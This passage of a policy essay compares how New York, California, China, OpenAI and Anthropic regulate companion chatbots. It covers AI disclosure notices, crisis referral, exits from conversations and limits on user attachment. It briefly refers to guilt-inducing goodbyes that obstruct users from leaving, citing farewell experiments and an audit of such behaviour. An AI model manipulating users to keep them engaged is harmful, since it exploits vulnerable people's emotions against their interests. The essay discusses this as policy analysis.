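Researchers could settle much of this by randomly assigning established users to one of three versions of an app. The first would disclose that the companion is AI only at sign-up and when the user asks, the second would repeat the notice at fixed intervals, and the third would give it when the user seemed confused. The researchers would record distress straight after each notice, then compare the groups' attachment and contact with other people two months later. Until someone runs such a trial, a clear notice at sign-up and an honest answer whenever a user sincerely asks seem better supported than reminders at fixed intervals.

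### Whether to discourage attachment itself

The rules are most similar on emergencies. New York and California require referral to crisis services, China requires intervention, and both developers test how their models respond to suicidal users. China's draft went further than the American laws by requiring a person to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide. A human takeover might save someone whom a referral would not, but it requires trained staff at all hours, and some people confide in a chatbot because nobody else is listening.

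There is less agreement on how chatbots should respond when users want to end a conversation. China's draft bans any obstacle to leaving. OpenAI's 2025 document bars its models from using psychological manipulation to pursue an agenda of their own, and Anthropic doesn't want people to return to Claude out of compulsion, so a guilt-inducing goodbye would break either company's rules. The New York and California laws have no rule against obstructing users who want to leave, although the farewell experiments provide strong reason to add one.

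The rules conflict over users' attachment to chatbots. The two American laws concern what users know and what happens in a crisis, and do not limit how attached adults can become. OpenAI and Anthropic accept emotional support but want their models to protect the user's other relationships. China's regulators say companies should detect and limit dependence, and Maurich Novelli and colleagues would discourage people from seeing a chatbot as a companion at all.

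Each approach would treat a housebound widow who talks to a companion chatbot for three hours a day differently. In New York, she would get a notice and could carry on. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model could keep her company and ask after her son, but couldn't tell her that it understood her better than he did. A Chinese platform might have to decide whether her use was excessive. It would need to learn a lot about her to decide well, because three hours could be harmless for her but too much for a student who is skipping lectures.

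Regulators have a practical reason to regulate what a chatbot does before trying to regulate how attached its users become. They could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of how chatbots respond to goodbyes every month without reading any real user's messages. Enforcing a limit on attachment would require the company, and perhaps the regulator, to monitor users' most private conversations.
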